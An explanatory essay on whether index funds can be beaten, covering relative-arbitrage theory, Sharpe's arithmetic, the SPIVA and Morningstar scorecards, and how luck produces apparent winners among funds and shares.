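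Real markets have thousands of stocks whose prospects change. Fernholz and Karatzas acknowledge that the expected returns and covariances the rule requires are "quite hard to estimate in practice". The theorem about the ratio therefore applies to a portfolio that nobody can identify. An investor who applies Kelly's rule with the wrong probabilities holds a different portfolio, which is just one of the rivals in the theorem.

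### Surviving whatever other investors do

The coin pays even money no matter how many people bet on heads, whereas investors who buy a share push up its price. Chen reviews models from evolutionary finance that include this effect. In the basic model, each asset pays out once, one period after people buy it. The money that investors put into an asset sets its price. Its holders share the payoff in proportion to their holdings and reinvest everything. An investor survives if her share of all wealth stays above some positive level for ever.

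In these models Kelly's rule becomes "betting one's beliefs": an investor divides her money among the assets in proportion to the payoffs she expects from them, and ignores their prices. Chen's central result is that an investor who follows this rule and has correct beliefs survives, whatever strategies the others use. Any other surviving rule that responds only to events in the world, and not to what other investors do, must become more and more like this one.

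Suppose an umbrella maker pays out only in wet years and an ice-cream maker only in dry years, and 60% of years are wet. Ann and Ben start with equal wealth. Every year, Ann puts 60% of her money into umbrellas and 40% into ice cream, while Ben splits his equally. Each wet year multiplies Ann's wealth relative to Ben's by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and each dry year multiplies it by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. After 100 years she typically has 7.5 times as much as he does, but there is an 18% chance she has less.

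An investor in an index fund also survives. She buys in proportion to market value, so she owns the same fraction of every asset and collects that fraction of every payoff. Her share of wealth therefore never changes. Chen's uniqueness result doesn't cover her, because her purchases depend on market prices. Ann's share will grow, but only because Ann is right about how often it rains, which the index investor doesn't need to know.

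### Portfolios that must overtake the market

Robert Fernholz, who managed money at the investment firm INTECH, found portfolios that need no forecasts because their weights depend only on the current sizes of the companies. He and Karatzas, a mathematician at Columbia University, call a portfolio a relative arbitrage if it dominates the market over some fixed period. In the stronger version, the portfolio is certain to be ahead of the market at the end of that period.

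A market with two companies shows where the gain comes from. A and B start at the same size. A doubles in the first year, then either halves or doubles again in the second, while B doesn't change in either year. One investor puts $100 into the whole market and holds it. Another splits $100 equally between the two companies and restores the equal split after the first year.

| Second year | Market | Equal split | Equal split ÷ market | Change in diversity | Accumulated volatility |
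|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A halves | $100 | $112.50 | 1.125 | 1.00 | 1.125 |
| A doubles | $250 | $225 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.125 |

Diversity measures how evenly the market's value is spread among the companies. For this portfolio, it is measured by the geometric mean of their market shares. That starts at √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5 and falls to √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.4 if A ends up four times as large as B, a change by a factor of 0.8. The other factor comes from rebalancing, which sells some of whatever has risen and buys some of whatever has fallen. This factor is 1.125 in both futures, because the ratio of the two prices doubles or halves each year in both.

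Fernholz's master formula gives the same result for a large family of portfolios, which he called functionally generated. Each has its own measure of market diversity, and the logarithm of the portfolio's wealth relative to the market is the change in the logarithm of that measure plus a volatility term. For the portfolios that matter here, the volatility term never falls. The investor loses when the market becomes more concentrated, but that loss has a limit, while the volatility term has none. *Volatility and Arbitrage* (2016) gives a general condition for being certain to win by a given date. In the additive version of the formula, the volatility accumulated by that date must be certain to exceed the starting value of the diversity measure.

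The volatility term keeps growing as long as share prices keep moving enough relative to one another and no company comes to make up nearly the whole market, which would leave almost nothing to rebalance.

#### How long is long enough

The standard example is the diversity-weighted portfolio, which sets each company's weight in proportion to its market value raised to a power p between 0 and 1. If p is ½, a company that is 100 times larger than another receives only ten times as much money. Fernholz and Karatzas prove that this portfolio is certain to be ahead of the market after

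T = 2 log n / (p × ε × δ) years.

The number of companies is n, and δ is the minimum average share of the market outside the largest company over the period. ε is a lower bound on the variance of the stocks. If every stock has swings of at least 20% a year that are unrelated to those of the others, ε is 0.04.

For a market of 500 companies in which the largest never averages more than a tenth of total value, with p = ½, the formula gives 2 × 6.21/(0.5 × 0.04 × 0.9), or about 690 years. Even then, the theorem guarantees only that the investor is ahead, perhaps by very little. Until that point, in the theorem's worst case, her wealth could fall to a five-hundredth of the market investor's.

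Other portfolios are guaranteed to win sooner. One that Fernholz and Karatzas base on entropy, a measure of spread from information theory, only requires average volatility to stay above a minimum level. If the market is as spread out as one with 100 equal companies, and the average stock swings by 25% a year relative to the market, this portfolio is certain to win after about 150 years. Larsson and Ruf (2020), in *Relative Arbitrage*, calculated the shortest time needed to guarantee a win in any sufficiently volatile market of three companies. If each company's market share varies by about eight percentage points a year, that time is about 14 years, compared with up to 35 for the standard strategy. In a market of hundreds of companies, each company's share moves far less, so a guaranteed win takes much longer.

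Fernholz and Karatzas also prove that, under the same two conditions, an investor can be certain to beat the market over any period, however short. Their method combines a huge holding of the market with a small bet against another portfolio. Suppose an investor wants to be certain of winning within ten years and builds the bet around a company with 8% of the market. On the assumptions above, she needs about 26 billion billion dollars in the market for each dollar she bets, more than 100,000 times the value of all the world's shares. Her certain gain is at most what that one dollar would have become in the index.

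#### The forecast inside the conditions

These portfolios need no forecast of any particular share, but the conditions are a kind of forecast. Fernholz, Karatzas and Kardaras (2008), in *Diversity and relative arbitrage in equity markets*, call diversity "delicate". In their model, the largest company stays below a fixed ceiling only if its growth rate becomes strongly negative as it approaches the ceiling, while the other companies keep growing. If every company has a constant growth rate, the market can't stay diverse in the long run. Someone who is certain that the ceiling will hold is therefore certain that the largest company will do badly whenever it comes close, so it is less surprising that she can turn this knowledge into a certain profit.

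The ceiling looks safe today. In 2025 even the largest American company made up less than a tenth of the S&P 500, and governments would probably step in long before one firm owned 90% of the market. But Larsson and Ruf note that it is difficult to establish statistically whether the floor under volatility holds in Fernholz's original form, which is one reason later work relies on averages. Past averages are easy to measure, but the theorem requires them to hold for the next 150 years.

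Without assuming diversity, Constantinos Kardaras (2008) proved in *Balance, Growth and Diversity of Financial Markets* that either one investor will surely beat the whole market in the long run by an arbitrarily large margin, or a single company will absorb all the market's capital, or both.

1. Suppose nobody can pull ahead of the market without limit. Then each company's market share must behave almost like a fair game, in which the best forecast of the future share is today's share. If shares moved predictably, investors could exploit it.
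2. A market share can't go below 0% or above 100%, and a fair game within fixed limits must eventually settle down.
3. While two distinct companies both have some of the market, their prices keep moving relative to each other, so their shares can't settle.
4. The shares can therefore come to rest only when one company has everything.

If the market is exactly fair, a company with 8% of it has an 8% chance of being the one that ends up as the whole market. Kardaras calls such a market perfectly balanced, and in it the index fund is the growth-optimal portfolio.

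Within this model, anyone who believes that nobody can beat the index even in the very long run must also believe that one company will come to make up almost the whole market. Kardaras also finds the alternative unacceptable, because an investor who keeps pulling ahead of the market would eventually own more than all of it. Fernholz's theorems have the same limitation, because they describe an investor too small to move prices, and she would not stay small. Real markets can escape the dilemma because they keep gaining new companies, while the model's list of companies is fixed. The theorem also gives no timescale, so it offers little guidance to someone saving for retirement.

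### The record so far, and the cost of trading

The guaranteed waiting times, such as 690 years, assume the worst case, so such portfolios can be tested over shorter periods. Fernholz and Karatzas simulated the diversity-weighted portfolio with p = ½ on the 1,000 largest American stocks from 1956 to 2005. The volatility term added about 40 percentage points over the 50 years, or 0.8 a year, before trading costs. That is less than the 1% annual fee of the expensive index fund in the previous section.

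Rising concentration can cancel such a gain for a long time. If the measure of diversity falls by 20%, a gain of 0.8 points a year takes about 28 years to make up the loss. Fernholz and Karatzas found that between 1927 and 2004, diversity in the American market tended to return to its average, but trends lasted 10 to 20 years, with low points in the Great Depression, the early 1970s and the late 1990s. An investor who started just before one of those declines could have trailed the index for much of her working life.

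The portfolios also have to trade constantly, while an index fund barely trades. *Functional portfolio optimization in stochastic portfolio theory* (2021) tested such portfolios and found that all of them performed worse relative to the index as trading costs rose from zero to 0.45% of each trade. *The impact of proportional transaction costs on systematically generated portfolios* (2019) found that these costs reduced the performance of the equally weighted portfolio more than that of the entropy-weighted one. However, *Functionally Generated Portfolios Under Stochastic Transaction Costs* (2025) gives a proof that the diversity-weighted portfolio is still certain to win when trading costs vary at random, if the investor rebalances rarely enough and waits until the date by which the win is guaranteed.

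Monoyios and Pricilia (2025), in *Neural Functionally Generated Portfolios*, trained a neural network to find the best measure of diversity from 200 days of prices, then tested the resulting portfolio on the next 20 days. They repeated this over five years of data on a handful of large technology stocks such as Apple and Microsoft. The portfolio beat the market by an average of about 7.9% per test, compared with 1.2% for equal weighting, and they call the method's performance "unquestionable".

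There are good reasons to question this result. A gain of 7.9% in each of 52 consecutive tests would compound to about sixty times the market's wealth in some four years. The network also did almost exactly as well on artificial prices as on real ones, which suggests that the gain comes from the test's design. The "market" in the test contained only the chosen stocks, already known to have succeeded, and weighted them by share price instead of company value. The paper also leaves trading costs to future work.

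### Which of the winners is best?

Even if both conditions hold, they don't single out one strategy. Pal and Wong proved in *The Geometry of Relative Arbitrage* (2015) that, among portfolios whose weights depend only on companies' current market shares, essentially only those in Fernholz's family can be guaranteed to beat the market on these conditions alone. That family contains infinitely many portfolios.

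Ranking them requires further assumptions. *Convex Order and Arbitrage* (Zhang, 2023), an undergraduate thesis that appeared online in 2025, gives one sufficient condition. A portfolio is certain to be ahead of another eventually if its volatility term grows faster by at least some fixed amount a year and the other portfolio's diversity measure has an upper limit. Zhang also conjectures that this ranking is related to convex order, which describes when one probability distribution is more spread out than another with the same average.

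Convex order has a proven link to arbitrage in option prices, but for Fernholz's portfolios the link remains a conjecture. Suppose interest rates are zero, and the right to buy a share for $100 in one year's time costs $10, while the right to buy it for $100 in two years' time costs $9. A trader can sell the first, buy the second and keep $1. If the share is below $100 after one year, she owes nothing. If it is at $130, she pays the $30 she owes, sells a borrowed share for $130, and has $100 left, enough to buy the share back a year later under her own option. Any trader can see this opportunity in today's prices without assuming anything about the future, so it is unlikely to last.

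Without extra assumptions, no single strategy ranks above all the others. Wong (2014), in *Optimization of Relative Arbitrage*, showed that no other smoothly varying portfolio of this kind is sure to beat the equally weighted portfolio in every diverse and volatile market. For each alternative, there is some such market in which its wealth shrinks towards zero relative to that of the equally weighted portfolio. No other such portfolio is sure to beat the entropy-weighted portfolio either, so neither of the two is sure to beat the other. With two companies, the entropy-weighted portfolio wins in the long run if the market stays volatile and the companies stay close enough to equal in size. An investor choosing between the two portfolios on these grounds would have to know in advance that the companies will stay that close in size.

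## What does the case for index funds prove?

Someone who buys an index fund doesn't need an opinion about which companies will grow or how similar in size they will stay. The best-known argument for buying one doesn't rely on forecasts either. The economist William Sharpe published it in 1991, the year after he shared the Nobel prize, and it consists almost entirely of addition.

### Sharpe's arithmetic

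Suppose a country's shares are worth $100 billion. Index funds own 40% of every company, and active investors, meaning everyone who doesn't hold the whole market in proportion, own the other 60%. Over the next year the shares return 10%, including dividends, which brings the total to $110 billion. The index funds' 40% is now worth $44 billion. The active investors have the other $66 billion, so as a group they have also gained 10%. Trading among themselves could only shift gains from one active investor to another.

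Costs come off that return. Suppose they are 0.05% for the index funds and 0.75% for the active ones.

| Investors | Money at the start | Return before costs | Return after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index funds | $40 billion | 10% | 9.95% |
| One large active fund | $30 billion | 13% | 12.25% |
| Six small active funds | $5 billion each | 7% | 6.25% |
| All active funds together | $60 billion | 10% | 9.25% |

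The average active dollar ends up 0.7 percentage points behind the average index dollar, which is exactly the difference in costs. The real difference has been about as large. *Passive Investors, Active Traders and Strategic Delegation of Price Discovery* (Jezek, 2009) cites an estimate by the economist Kenneth French that active investing in American shares between 1980 and 2006 cost 0.67% of the whole market's value each year more than passive investing would have.

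The arithmetic limits only the average return of active investors, and individual returns can differ widely from that average. The large fund in the table beats the index funds by 2.3 points, and could do so every year. The arithmetic also doesn't prove that most active funds lose to the index. Six of the seven trail it here, but if the large fund had earned 7% and the small ones 13%, six of the seven would have beaten it, with the same averages. Active investors also include private share-pickers, pension funds and company founders, so every mutual fund in the country could beat the index if those other investors lost enough to them.

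The arithmetic also doesn't show which index to hold, because it works for any group of shares. Someone who bought the whole Japanese market at the end of 1989 did better than the average active investor in the same shares, after costs, but Japanese share prices took until 2024 to regain their 1989 peak. Sharpe's argument doesn't answer the objector on LessWrong who kept asking "which market?"

### When index funds have to trade

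In the example, the index funds own 40% of every company throughout the year and never buy or sell. Jezek points out that real index funds have to trade, because companies issue new shares, buy back old ones, and join or leave the stock market. Lasse Pedersen, a finance professor who also works for the investment firm AQR, based a 2018 reply to Sharpe on this point. He argued that active investors can profit by trading with index funds, so active investors as a group may be worth their fees.

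Suppose a new company worth $5 billion joins the market in the example, and active investors own all of it. The index funds need to buy 40% of it, or $2 billion. If the active investors know this and charge 5% too much, they gain $100 million at the index funds' expense. This lowers the index funds' return by 0.25 percentage points and raises the active investors' return by 0.17, so the index funds' lead after costs shrinks from 0.70 points to 0.28. If the active investors charge 10% too much, the average actively invested dollar earns more after costs than the average indexed dollar.

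Jezek notes that index funds usually stay very close to their indices, but this doesn't show that they lose little on forced trades. When a company joins an index, the index adds it at that day's market price. A fund that pays the same inflated price matches its index perfectly, but its investors have still overpaid. So Sharpe's conclusion depends on whether active investors' extra costs are larger than what they can make from index funds' forced trades, which has to be measured.

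### Do prices already contain the news?

Sharpe's argument would hold even if every share price were wrong, because index funds and active investors as a group own the same shares. The stronger claim that no alternative has an edge over the index needs a theory about prices, usually the efficient market hypothesis. In 1970 Eugene Fama defined an efficient market as one in which prices always fully reflect available information. In such a market, if a drug company announces a successful trial, its share price jumps before most people have read the news, and buying the share afterwards brings no more than a normal return for its risk.

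It is hard to test whether the market prices shares correctly, because nobody can identify an abnormal return without knowing what a normal one is. Suppose a researcher finds that the shares of heavily indebted companies returned 11% a year over fifty years while the market returned 8%. If risk means only how far a share moves with the market, and these shares move no more than average, they should have returned 8%, so the market mispriced them. But investors may also want a higher return from shares that do worst in slumps, when people lose their jobs. In that case 11% may be the normal return for such shares, and buying them gives no advantage once risk is taken into account.

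The same data can count against market efficiency under one model of risk and fit it under another, because any test of efficiency also tests a model of risk. Economists call this the joint-hypothesis problem. A defender of efficiency can usually blame the model for an unfavorable result, and a critic can usually find a model under which the market looks inefficient.

The decision to buy an index fund doesn't depend much on whether markets are efficient. Jezek quotes a survey sent to more than 4,000 American finance professors. They disagreed about market efficiency, but twice as many invested passively as actively, and their views on efficiency had little influence on that choice. This doesn't surprise him. A professor who believes that many prices are wrong, but doesn't know which ones, still gets the market's return from an index fund.

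### Who pays for the research?

Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz argued in 1980 that share prices can't always reflect all available information. Suppose it costs $1 million a year to study an oil company properly. If the share price already reflected everything the study could reveal, an investor who paid for it would earn the same as everyone else, minus $1 million. So nobody would pay, and the price would drift away from the company's real prospects. Once it had drifted far enough, a fund could buy $20 million of the shares, gain 5% when the price recovered, and earn back the cost of the study. Prices can therefore settle only where they are wrong by about enough to cover the cost of the research.

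On this theory, some investors beat the index before costs, and not by luck. After costs, the last investors to take up research only match the index, while those who can do research more cheaply still beat it.

A market made up only of index funds couldn't last. Nobody would compare companies, and the funds would have to buy their share of every new company at whatever price its founders asked. The first investor to read the accounts and turn down the worst companies would earn more than the funds.

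It is less clear where indexing would stop short of that point. The usual view is that indexing limits itself, because prices become less accurate as more people index, which makes research more profitable. Jezek doubted this because well-informed investors profit mainly from less-informed active investors, and hardly at all from index funds, which hold a share of the whole market. If the less informed switch to index funds, the well informed have fewer people to profit from, however wrong prices become. Jezek therefore expected index funds to keep growing, with "no invisible hand" to stop them.

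In 2008 index funds held 13% of the money in American equity mutual funds. By about 2024 passive funds had overtaken active ones, according to research by Morningstar reported in Financial Planning's *Investment scorecard 'systematically' understates active performance, study says*. A review of the research by Theresa Hamacher, summarised on the Investment Adviser Association's *Research & Publications* page, found that more passive investing is associated with less efficient markets, and concluded that a stable balance may be harder to reach than the traditional theory implies. The association represents investment advisers and has a council that advocates for active managers, so it has a reason to publicise this finding. However, the finding is consistent with the earlier argument by Jezek, who has no such interest.

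### A skilled manager whose customers gain nothing

Jonathan Berk and Richard Green published a theory in 2004 that explains how good managers could exist while their customers do no better than index investors. Suppose a manager who charges 1% a year is very good at finding bargains among small companies. With $100 million, she beats the index by 4% a year before fees. But bigger orders push up the prices she pays, so each further $100 million reduces her lead by one percentage point.

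| Size of fund | Lead over the index before fees | Customers' lead after fees | Her yearly income |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 4% | 3% | $1 million |
| $200 million | 3% | 2% | $2 million |
| $400 million | 1% | 0% | $4 million |

While the fund is small, its customers beat the index after fees, so other investors put in money until the fund reaches $400 million and that lead is gone. The manager is as skilled as before and makes $4 million a year more than the index would have made with the same money, but she takes all of it in fees. A researcher who looks only at returns after fees can't tell her fund from an index fund.

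So evidence that customers of active funds gain nothing doesn't show that the managers lack skill. Under the theory, a saver could also correctly identify a brilliant manager and still gain no advantage, because other savers had identified her too.

Jezek bases his objection on Sharpe's arithmetic. If every fund's customers break even with the market after fees, the funds must beat the market before fees, and other active investors must lose the same amount to them. He sees little evidence that this happens. He thinks a better explanation for the industry's size is that customers are confused about how well active managers do, partly because some managers make their records look better than they are.

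### Counting the funds that fall behind

Since 2002, S&P Dow Jones Indices, which publishes the S&P 500, has published a scorecard called SPIVA (S&P Indices Versus Active). Edwards explains the method in *SPIVA By the Numbers*. S&P lists all the active funds on sale at the start of a period, then counts how many survived to the end and beat the index for their category. All the others count as failures, including any that closed or merged into another fund.

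In 2025, 79% of active funds that invest in large American companies trailed the S&P 500. *Measuring the Managers* (Ganti, 2026) reports that a majority of such funds beat the index in only three of 25 years. In the first half of 2026, 67% trailed (Ganti, Flaherty and Didio, 2026, *SPIVA U.S. Mid-Year 2026*). Results are usually worse over longer periods. Over the 20 years to 2025, 95% of all American share funds trailed a broad index of American shares (Swedroe, *Active Management's Persistent Failure*). Across the 17 national markets that Edwards compares, the share of funds that trailed ranges from 43% in China to 94% in South Africa.

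Fees explain only some of this. Ganti, Di Gioia and Flaherty's *SPIVA Institutional Scorecard* adds the funds' yearly fees back to their returns and recounts, though for only about two thirds of the funds.

| Funds, over ten years to 2025 | Trailed after fees | Trailed before fees |
|---|---|---|
| Large American companies | 86% | 78% |
| Small, fast-growing American companies | 66% | 44% |
| Medium-term bonds from reliable borrowers | 56% | 19% |

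Most managers who invest in large companies trail the index even before fees, which doesn't fit a theory in which funds gain at other investors' expense. Accounts run for large institutions did no better, with 82% trailing the S&P 500 before fees. Bond funds fit Berk and Green's theory better, since four managers in five beat the index and their customers came out roughly even. But a bond manager can also beat an index by buying slightly riskier bonds than those in the index, so the joint-hypothesis problem returns and we can't tell from this result whether these managers were skilled.

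The share of funds that trail their index also depends on which kinds of company do well. In 2025 the S&P 500 beat S&P's index of small companies by 12 points. This hurt large-company funds that held a few smaller firms, while only 41% of small-company funds trailed, perhaps because they could hold a few larger ones. In the first half of 2026 small companies did better than large ones, and 69% of small-company funds trailed. A sudden loss of skill among their managers is unlikely to explain the change.

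In addition, the headline figure counts funds, while Sharpe's arithmetic is about dollars. In 2025, 82.5% of large-company "core" funds, which favour neither cheap nor fast-growing shares, trailed the S&P 500. Ganti gives the core funds' average return as 14.3% if every fund counts equally and 19.7% if every dollar does, compared with 17.9% for the index. The average dollar in these funds therefore beat the index even though most of the funds trailed it, because some of the largest funds did well.

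Morningstar's rival scorecard reports both, and compares active funds with real index funds after fees, not with an index that costs nothing. *US Active/Passive Barometer* (Armour, Gorbatikov and Kowara, 2026) found that 38% of active funds survived and beat the average index fund of their type in 2025, and 21% did so over ten years. By June 2026 the ten-year figure had risen to about a quarter, according to InvestmentNews' *Active funds gained ground in 2026* (2026). Over the ten years to 2025, the success rate was 31% for cheap funds and 17% for expensive ones. The ten-year results for a few types of fund show how much the two ways of counting can differ.

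| Type of fund | Active funds that succeeded | Average active dollar, yearly return | Average index dollar, yearly return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large American, fast-growing | 4% | 15.7% | 17.9% |
| Large American, mixed | 8% | 13.2% | 14.5% |
| Large American, cheap | 20% | 11.3% | 11.2% |
| Small American, fast-growing | 37% | 10.2% | 10.0% |
| Medium-term bonds | 42% | 2.3% | 2.0% |
| Property companies worldwide | 46% | 3.8% | 2.7% |

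In four of these six types, the average active dollar did better than the average index dollar, although most of the active funds failed. Across all 20 types that Morningstar covers, active dollars were ahead in eight, behind in eleven and level in one. The case against active funds is very strong for large, fast-growing American companies, where the average active dollar trailed by 2.2 points a year, but weaker in the markets where the average active dollar kept up.

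### Should the scorecard count funds or money?

In May 2026 three finance professors, Martijn Cremers, Jon Fulkerson and Timothy Riley, published a working paper called *How the SPIVA U.S. Scorecard Understates the Performance of Actively Managed Mutual Funds*. They kept S&P's general approach but changed three of its rules, according to the Investment Adviser Association's *Active Management Performs Much Better Than SPIVA U.S. Scorecard States* (2026). They compared active funds with real index funds, counted money instead of funds, and judged a closed fund by its returns while it was open. All the periods below end in 2024.

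| Funds and period | S&P: share of funds that trailed | Cremers and colleagues: share of money that trailed |
|---|---|---|
| American shares, 1 year | 79% | 56% |
| American shares, 5 years | 85% | 57% |
| American shares, 20 years | 92% | 55% |
| Core large-company funds, 3 years | 81% | 46% |
| Bonds, 10 years | 71% | 37% |
| Bonds from riskier borrowers, 15 years | 74% | 12% |

Nearly everyone in this argument has money at stake. The association's Active Managers Council, whose stated mission is to "balance the narrative" about active and passive investing, supported the study. S&P licenses its indices to the funds that track them. Pareto Asset Management's *Fund-grading forensics* (2026) points out that S&P profits from the move to passive funds, and admits its own bias, since it comes from an active manager. The study's critic Powell works for a firm that sells index portfolios. So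 the rule changes have to be judged on their merits.

The comparison with real index funds is fair, since nobody can own an index for free. Morningstar's Jeffrey Ptak, whose analysis Powell reports, accepts it even though he criticizes the paper. Using real funds instead of the index doesn't change the figures much, because the largest index funds cost very little.

The share of funds that fail is useful to a saver who picks a fund at random, but counting money better shows how active funds' customers have done on the whole, and is closer to what Sharpe's arithmetic describes. Ptak found that the largest 1% of funds held about 34% of the assets and charged about half as much as the smallest quarter of funds, so a result weighted by money partly reflects customers' choice of cheap funds. Powell adds that funds grow large after good years, so weighting by size favours past winners. That objection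 applies when size is measured late in a period, but not when it is fixed at the start. S&P told Financial Planning that it counts funds on purpose, because active managers claim they can beat the market and the count tests that claim.

The treatment of closed funds is the hardest to judge. Suppose a fund beats the index by a percentage point a year for three years and then closes. Over a ten-year period, S&P counts it as a failure and the professors count it as a success. A customer's result depends on where the money went for the other seven years, which neither rule takes into account. Ptak looked at 78 riskier-bond funds that closed over a 20-year period. When they closed, 32 were ahead of their benchmark, so S&P's rule treats many decent records as failures. But more than half of those 32 had lasted less than half the period, and a lead over a few years can easily be luck.

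Even with all three changes, most of the money in American share funds, though only 55%, trailed over 20 years. For bonds, the changes reverse the conclusion. Active bond funds usually fail by the S&P count but usually succeed by the professors' figures, although both cover much the same funds.

### Portfolios picked by throwing darts

The economist Burton Malkiel wrote that a blindfolded monkey throwing darts at a newspaper's share listings could choose a portfolio as well as experts do. In 2013 Robert Arnott and colleagues tested portfolios chosen at random. Weba (2024), in *Investment strategies based on forecasts are (almost) useless*, reports that these matched or beat the market-weighted index in 96 of 100 trials. Arnott and his colleagues concluded that Malkiel had understated how well the monkey would do. They also tested sensible investment strategies and then inverted them, and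 both versions beat the index.

The usual explanation is that random portfolios have more of their money in small and cheap companies than the index does. Suppose a market has one giant company worth $910 billion and nine small ones worth $10 billion each. The index has 91% of its money in the giant. A portfolio split equally among three companies picked at random has, on average, only 10% in the giant. If the small companies return 10% and the giant 8%, the index returns about 8.2% and the random portfolios average 9.8%.

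Random picking also tends to put more into cheap shares than the index does. If a share's price doubles for no good reason, the index has twice as much money in it, but a monkey picking at random is no more likely to choose it than before. Opposite strategies, such as buying companies with rising profits and buying companies with falling profits, can both ignore company size and so put more into small companies than the index does. Beating the index is therefore weak evidence for the idea behind a strategy, unless the opposite strategy did worse.

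This is consistent with Sharpe's argument. A random portfolio is an active one, and if it beat the market, other active investors who held more of the large and expensive companies must have trailed the market. Whether the random portfolio had an edge depends on the model of risk. If small and cheap companies are riskier in some way that investors expect to be paid for, the portfolio just took more risk. If they aren't, the index was not the best strategy over those years, even among strategies that require no thought.

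The paper's findings don't imply that investors should have switched to small and cheap companies. Over the ten years to the end of 2025, S&P's index of small American companies returned 9.8% a year and the S&P 500 returned 14.8%, according to Ganti and colleagues. At those rates, $10,000 grew to about $25,500 in the small companies and about $39,800 in the S&P 500. Among the companies in the S&P 500, the cheap ones returned 11.7% a year and the fast-growing ones 17.0%.

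## Why is there always a winner afterwards, and how long does it take to tell skill from luck?

Some active funds would beat the index over ten years even if no manager had any skill at choosing shares. A saver who wants to know whether a winning fund's manager is skilled first needs to know how big a lead luck alone can produce.

### The best of a thousand strategies without skill

Suppose 1,000 strategies all have an edge of zero and a tracking error of 5%, meaning that the yearly difference between each strategy's return and its benchmark's has a standard deviation of five percentage points. Each strategy then finishes within five points of its benchmark in about two years out of three. Over five years, good and bad luck partly cancel out, so the standard deviation of a strategy's average yearly lead shrinks to 5/√5, or about 2.24 points.

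The best of the thousand will be much further ahead than that. If the strategies' luck is independent and follows a bell curve, the expected lead of the best of N strategies is approximately

s × [(1 − γ) × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(eN))].

Here s is the standard deviation of one strategy's average lead (2.24 points), γ is about 0.577, e is about 2.718, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a random draw from a standard bell curve falls below with probability p. *VST* (2026), a paper on AI agents that search for profitable trading strategies, uses this formula to estimate how good the best of 852 portfolios would look by chance.

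With 1,000 strategies, the formula starts from 3.09 standard deviations above the average, the level that one draw in a thousand exceeds. The best draw is usually a little higher, so the formula combines 3.09 with 3.38, the level that only one draw in 2,718 exceeds, to get about 3.25. At 2.24 points per standard deviation, that is a lead of about 7.3 points a year (the exact figure is 7.2). If the benchmark returns 8% a year, $10,000 grows to about $14,700 in five years, compared with about $20,300 in the luckiest strategy.

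| Number of strategies, all without an edge | Expected lead of the best over 5 years | Expected lead of the best over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.4 points a year | 1.7 points a year |
| 100 | 5.6 | 2.8 |
| 1,000 | 7.2 | 3.6 |
| 10,000 | 8.6 | 4.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 10.9 | 5.4 |

The lead grows slowly with the number of strategies and shrinks slowly with time. It takes four times as many years to halve it.

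Real strategies overlap. Two funds that hold nearly the same shares have nearly the same luck, so the best of a thousand real funds tends to have a smaller lead than the best of a thousand independent ones. Differences in tracking error increase the winner's lead. If 100 of the strategies had a tracking error of 10%, the best of those 100 would be expected to lead by about 11 points.

*A Reality Check for Data Snooping* (White, 2000) describes a swindler who sends a free market newsletter to 64,000 people, telling half of them that the market will rise next week and the other half that it will fall. The following week he writes only to the 32,000 who received the correct forecast, and again divides them in half. After six weeks, 1,000 people have seen six correct forecasts in a row and may be willing to pay for the seventh. The forecasts look like good evidence to them because they don't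 see the other 63,000 people. This is a selection effect, in which a record looks good because somebody selected it for looking good. It can happen without any dishonesty, as when an investor sorts a list of funds by past return.

### Forty-six companies out of 29,081

Individual shares produce more extreme winners than funds, because gains compound and a shareholder can't lose more than she put in. In *One Hundred Years in the U.S. Stock Markets*, Bessembinder (2026) calculated the lifetime returns of 29,754 American shares from 1926 to 2025. The median return was −6.9%, while the average was more than 30,000%.

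Bessembinder also measured how much richer each company made its shareholders than they would have been if they had held Treasury bills, which are short-term loans to the US government. The total came to $91 trillion.

| Companies | Number | Shareholders' gain compared with Treasury bills |
|---|---|---|
| Did worse than Treasury bills | 17,197 (59.1%) | −$10.7 trillion |
| Did better, by just enough in total to make up those losses | 10,802 (37.1%) | +$10.7 trillion |
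| The most successful | 1,082 (3.7%) | +$91 trillion |

Only 46 companies account for half of the $91 trillion, and Apple, Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon account for more than a fifth. The concentration has increased. Half of the gain up to 2016 came from 89 companies, while half of the gain from 2017 to 2025 came from just 13. Gains are also concentrated globally. According to the W. P. Carey School of Business' *Do stocks outperform Treasury bills?*, which summarises Bessembinder's research, 2.4% of companies worldwide accounted for all of the net gain between 1991 and 2020.

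So there was always a big winner to own. A dollar invested in the tobacco company Altria in January 1926 had grown to about $4.4 million by the end of 2025, compared with about $15,000 for a dollar in the whole American market. But an investor who picked 50 companies at random from the full list would have had only about an 8% chance of including any of the 46 that accounted for half the wealth the market generated. Someone who held the whole market owned all 46 without having to know which they were. *46 firms accounted for half the wealth generated by the stock market* (Morrow, 2026) quotes Bessembinder, who distinguishes identifying such shares in hindsight from identifying them in advance and tells investors to ask themselves whether they have the skill.

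Compounding can put a few companies far ahead of the rest even when all of them start with identical prospects. Suppose the shares of 1,000 companies each rise 60% or fall 40% every year, with equal probability. Each has an expected return of 10% a year. After 20 years, the average $100 holding has grown to $673, but the median holding has shrunk to $66, and 59% of the holdings have lost money. About 2% of the companies make up about half of the total value, and research could not have identified them in advance because they only happened to have at least 15 good years.

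The example shows that the size of Apple's success is weak evidence that somebody could have spotted it in advance. It doesn't prove that nobody could have, because real companies do have different prospects.

### Contests that skill rarely wins

A contest seems a fairer test of skill, because everyone chooses beforehand and the organisers record every entry. In the investment part of the M6 forecasting competition, 163 teams competed for a year, choosing a portfolio every four weeks from 50 American shares and 50 exchange-traded funds. They could bet on prices rising or falling. The organisers ranked the teams by return divided by how much it varied. The best teams did extremely well, and Staněk (2024) asked in *M6 Investment Challenge* whether they were more skilled than the others.

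When Staněk simulated 163 equally good teams, a standard statistical test wrongly found differences between them every time, because one year is too short to compare so many teams. He therefore recalibrated the test on artificial contests in which he randomly reversed the teams' bets, so that no team could have any skill. The recalibrated test gave a p-value of 0.926, which means that if all the teams were equally good, differences at least as large as the real ones would appear about 93% of the time. The M6 results therefore look much like chance. In another simulation, teams that chose their portfolios at random produced top scores as extreme as the real ones.

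This doesn't show that all the teams were equally good, because a year of results may not reveal differences in skill. Staněk measured this by simulating a contest between one unusual team and 162 teams that picked at random.

| The unusual team | Its expected score | Chance of coming first | Chance of reaching the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Also picks at random | 3.0 | 0.6% | 6.1% |
| Holds all 100 assets equally | 6.4 | 0.1% | 2.4% |
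| Can predict a little of the movement in prices | 11.8 | 1.5% | 14.6% |
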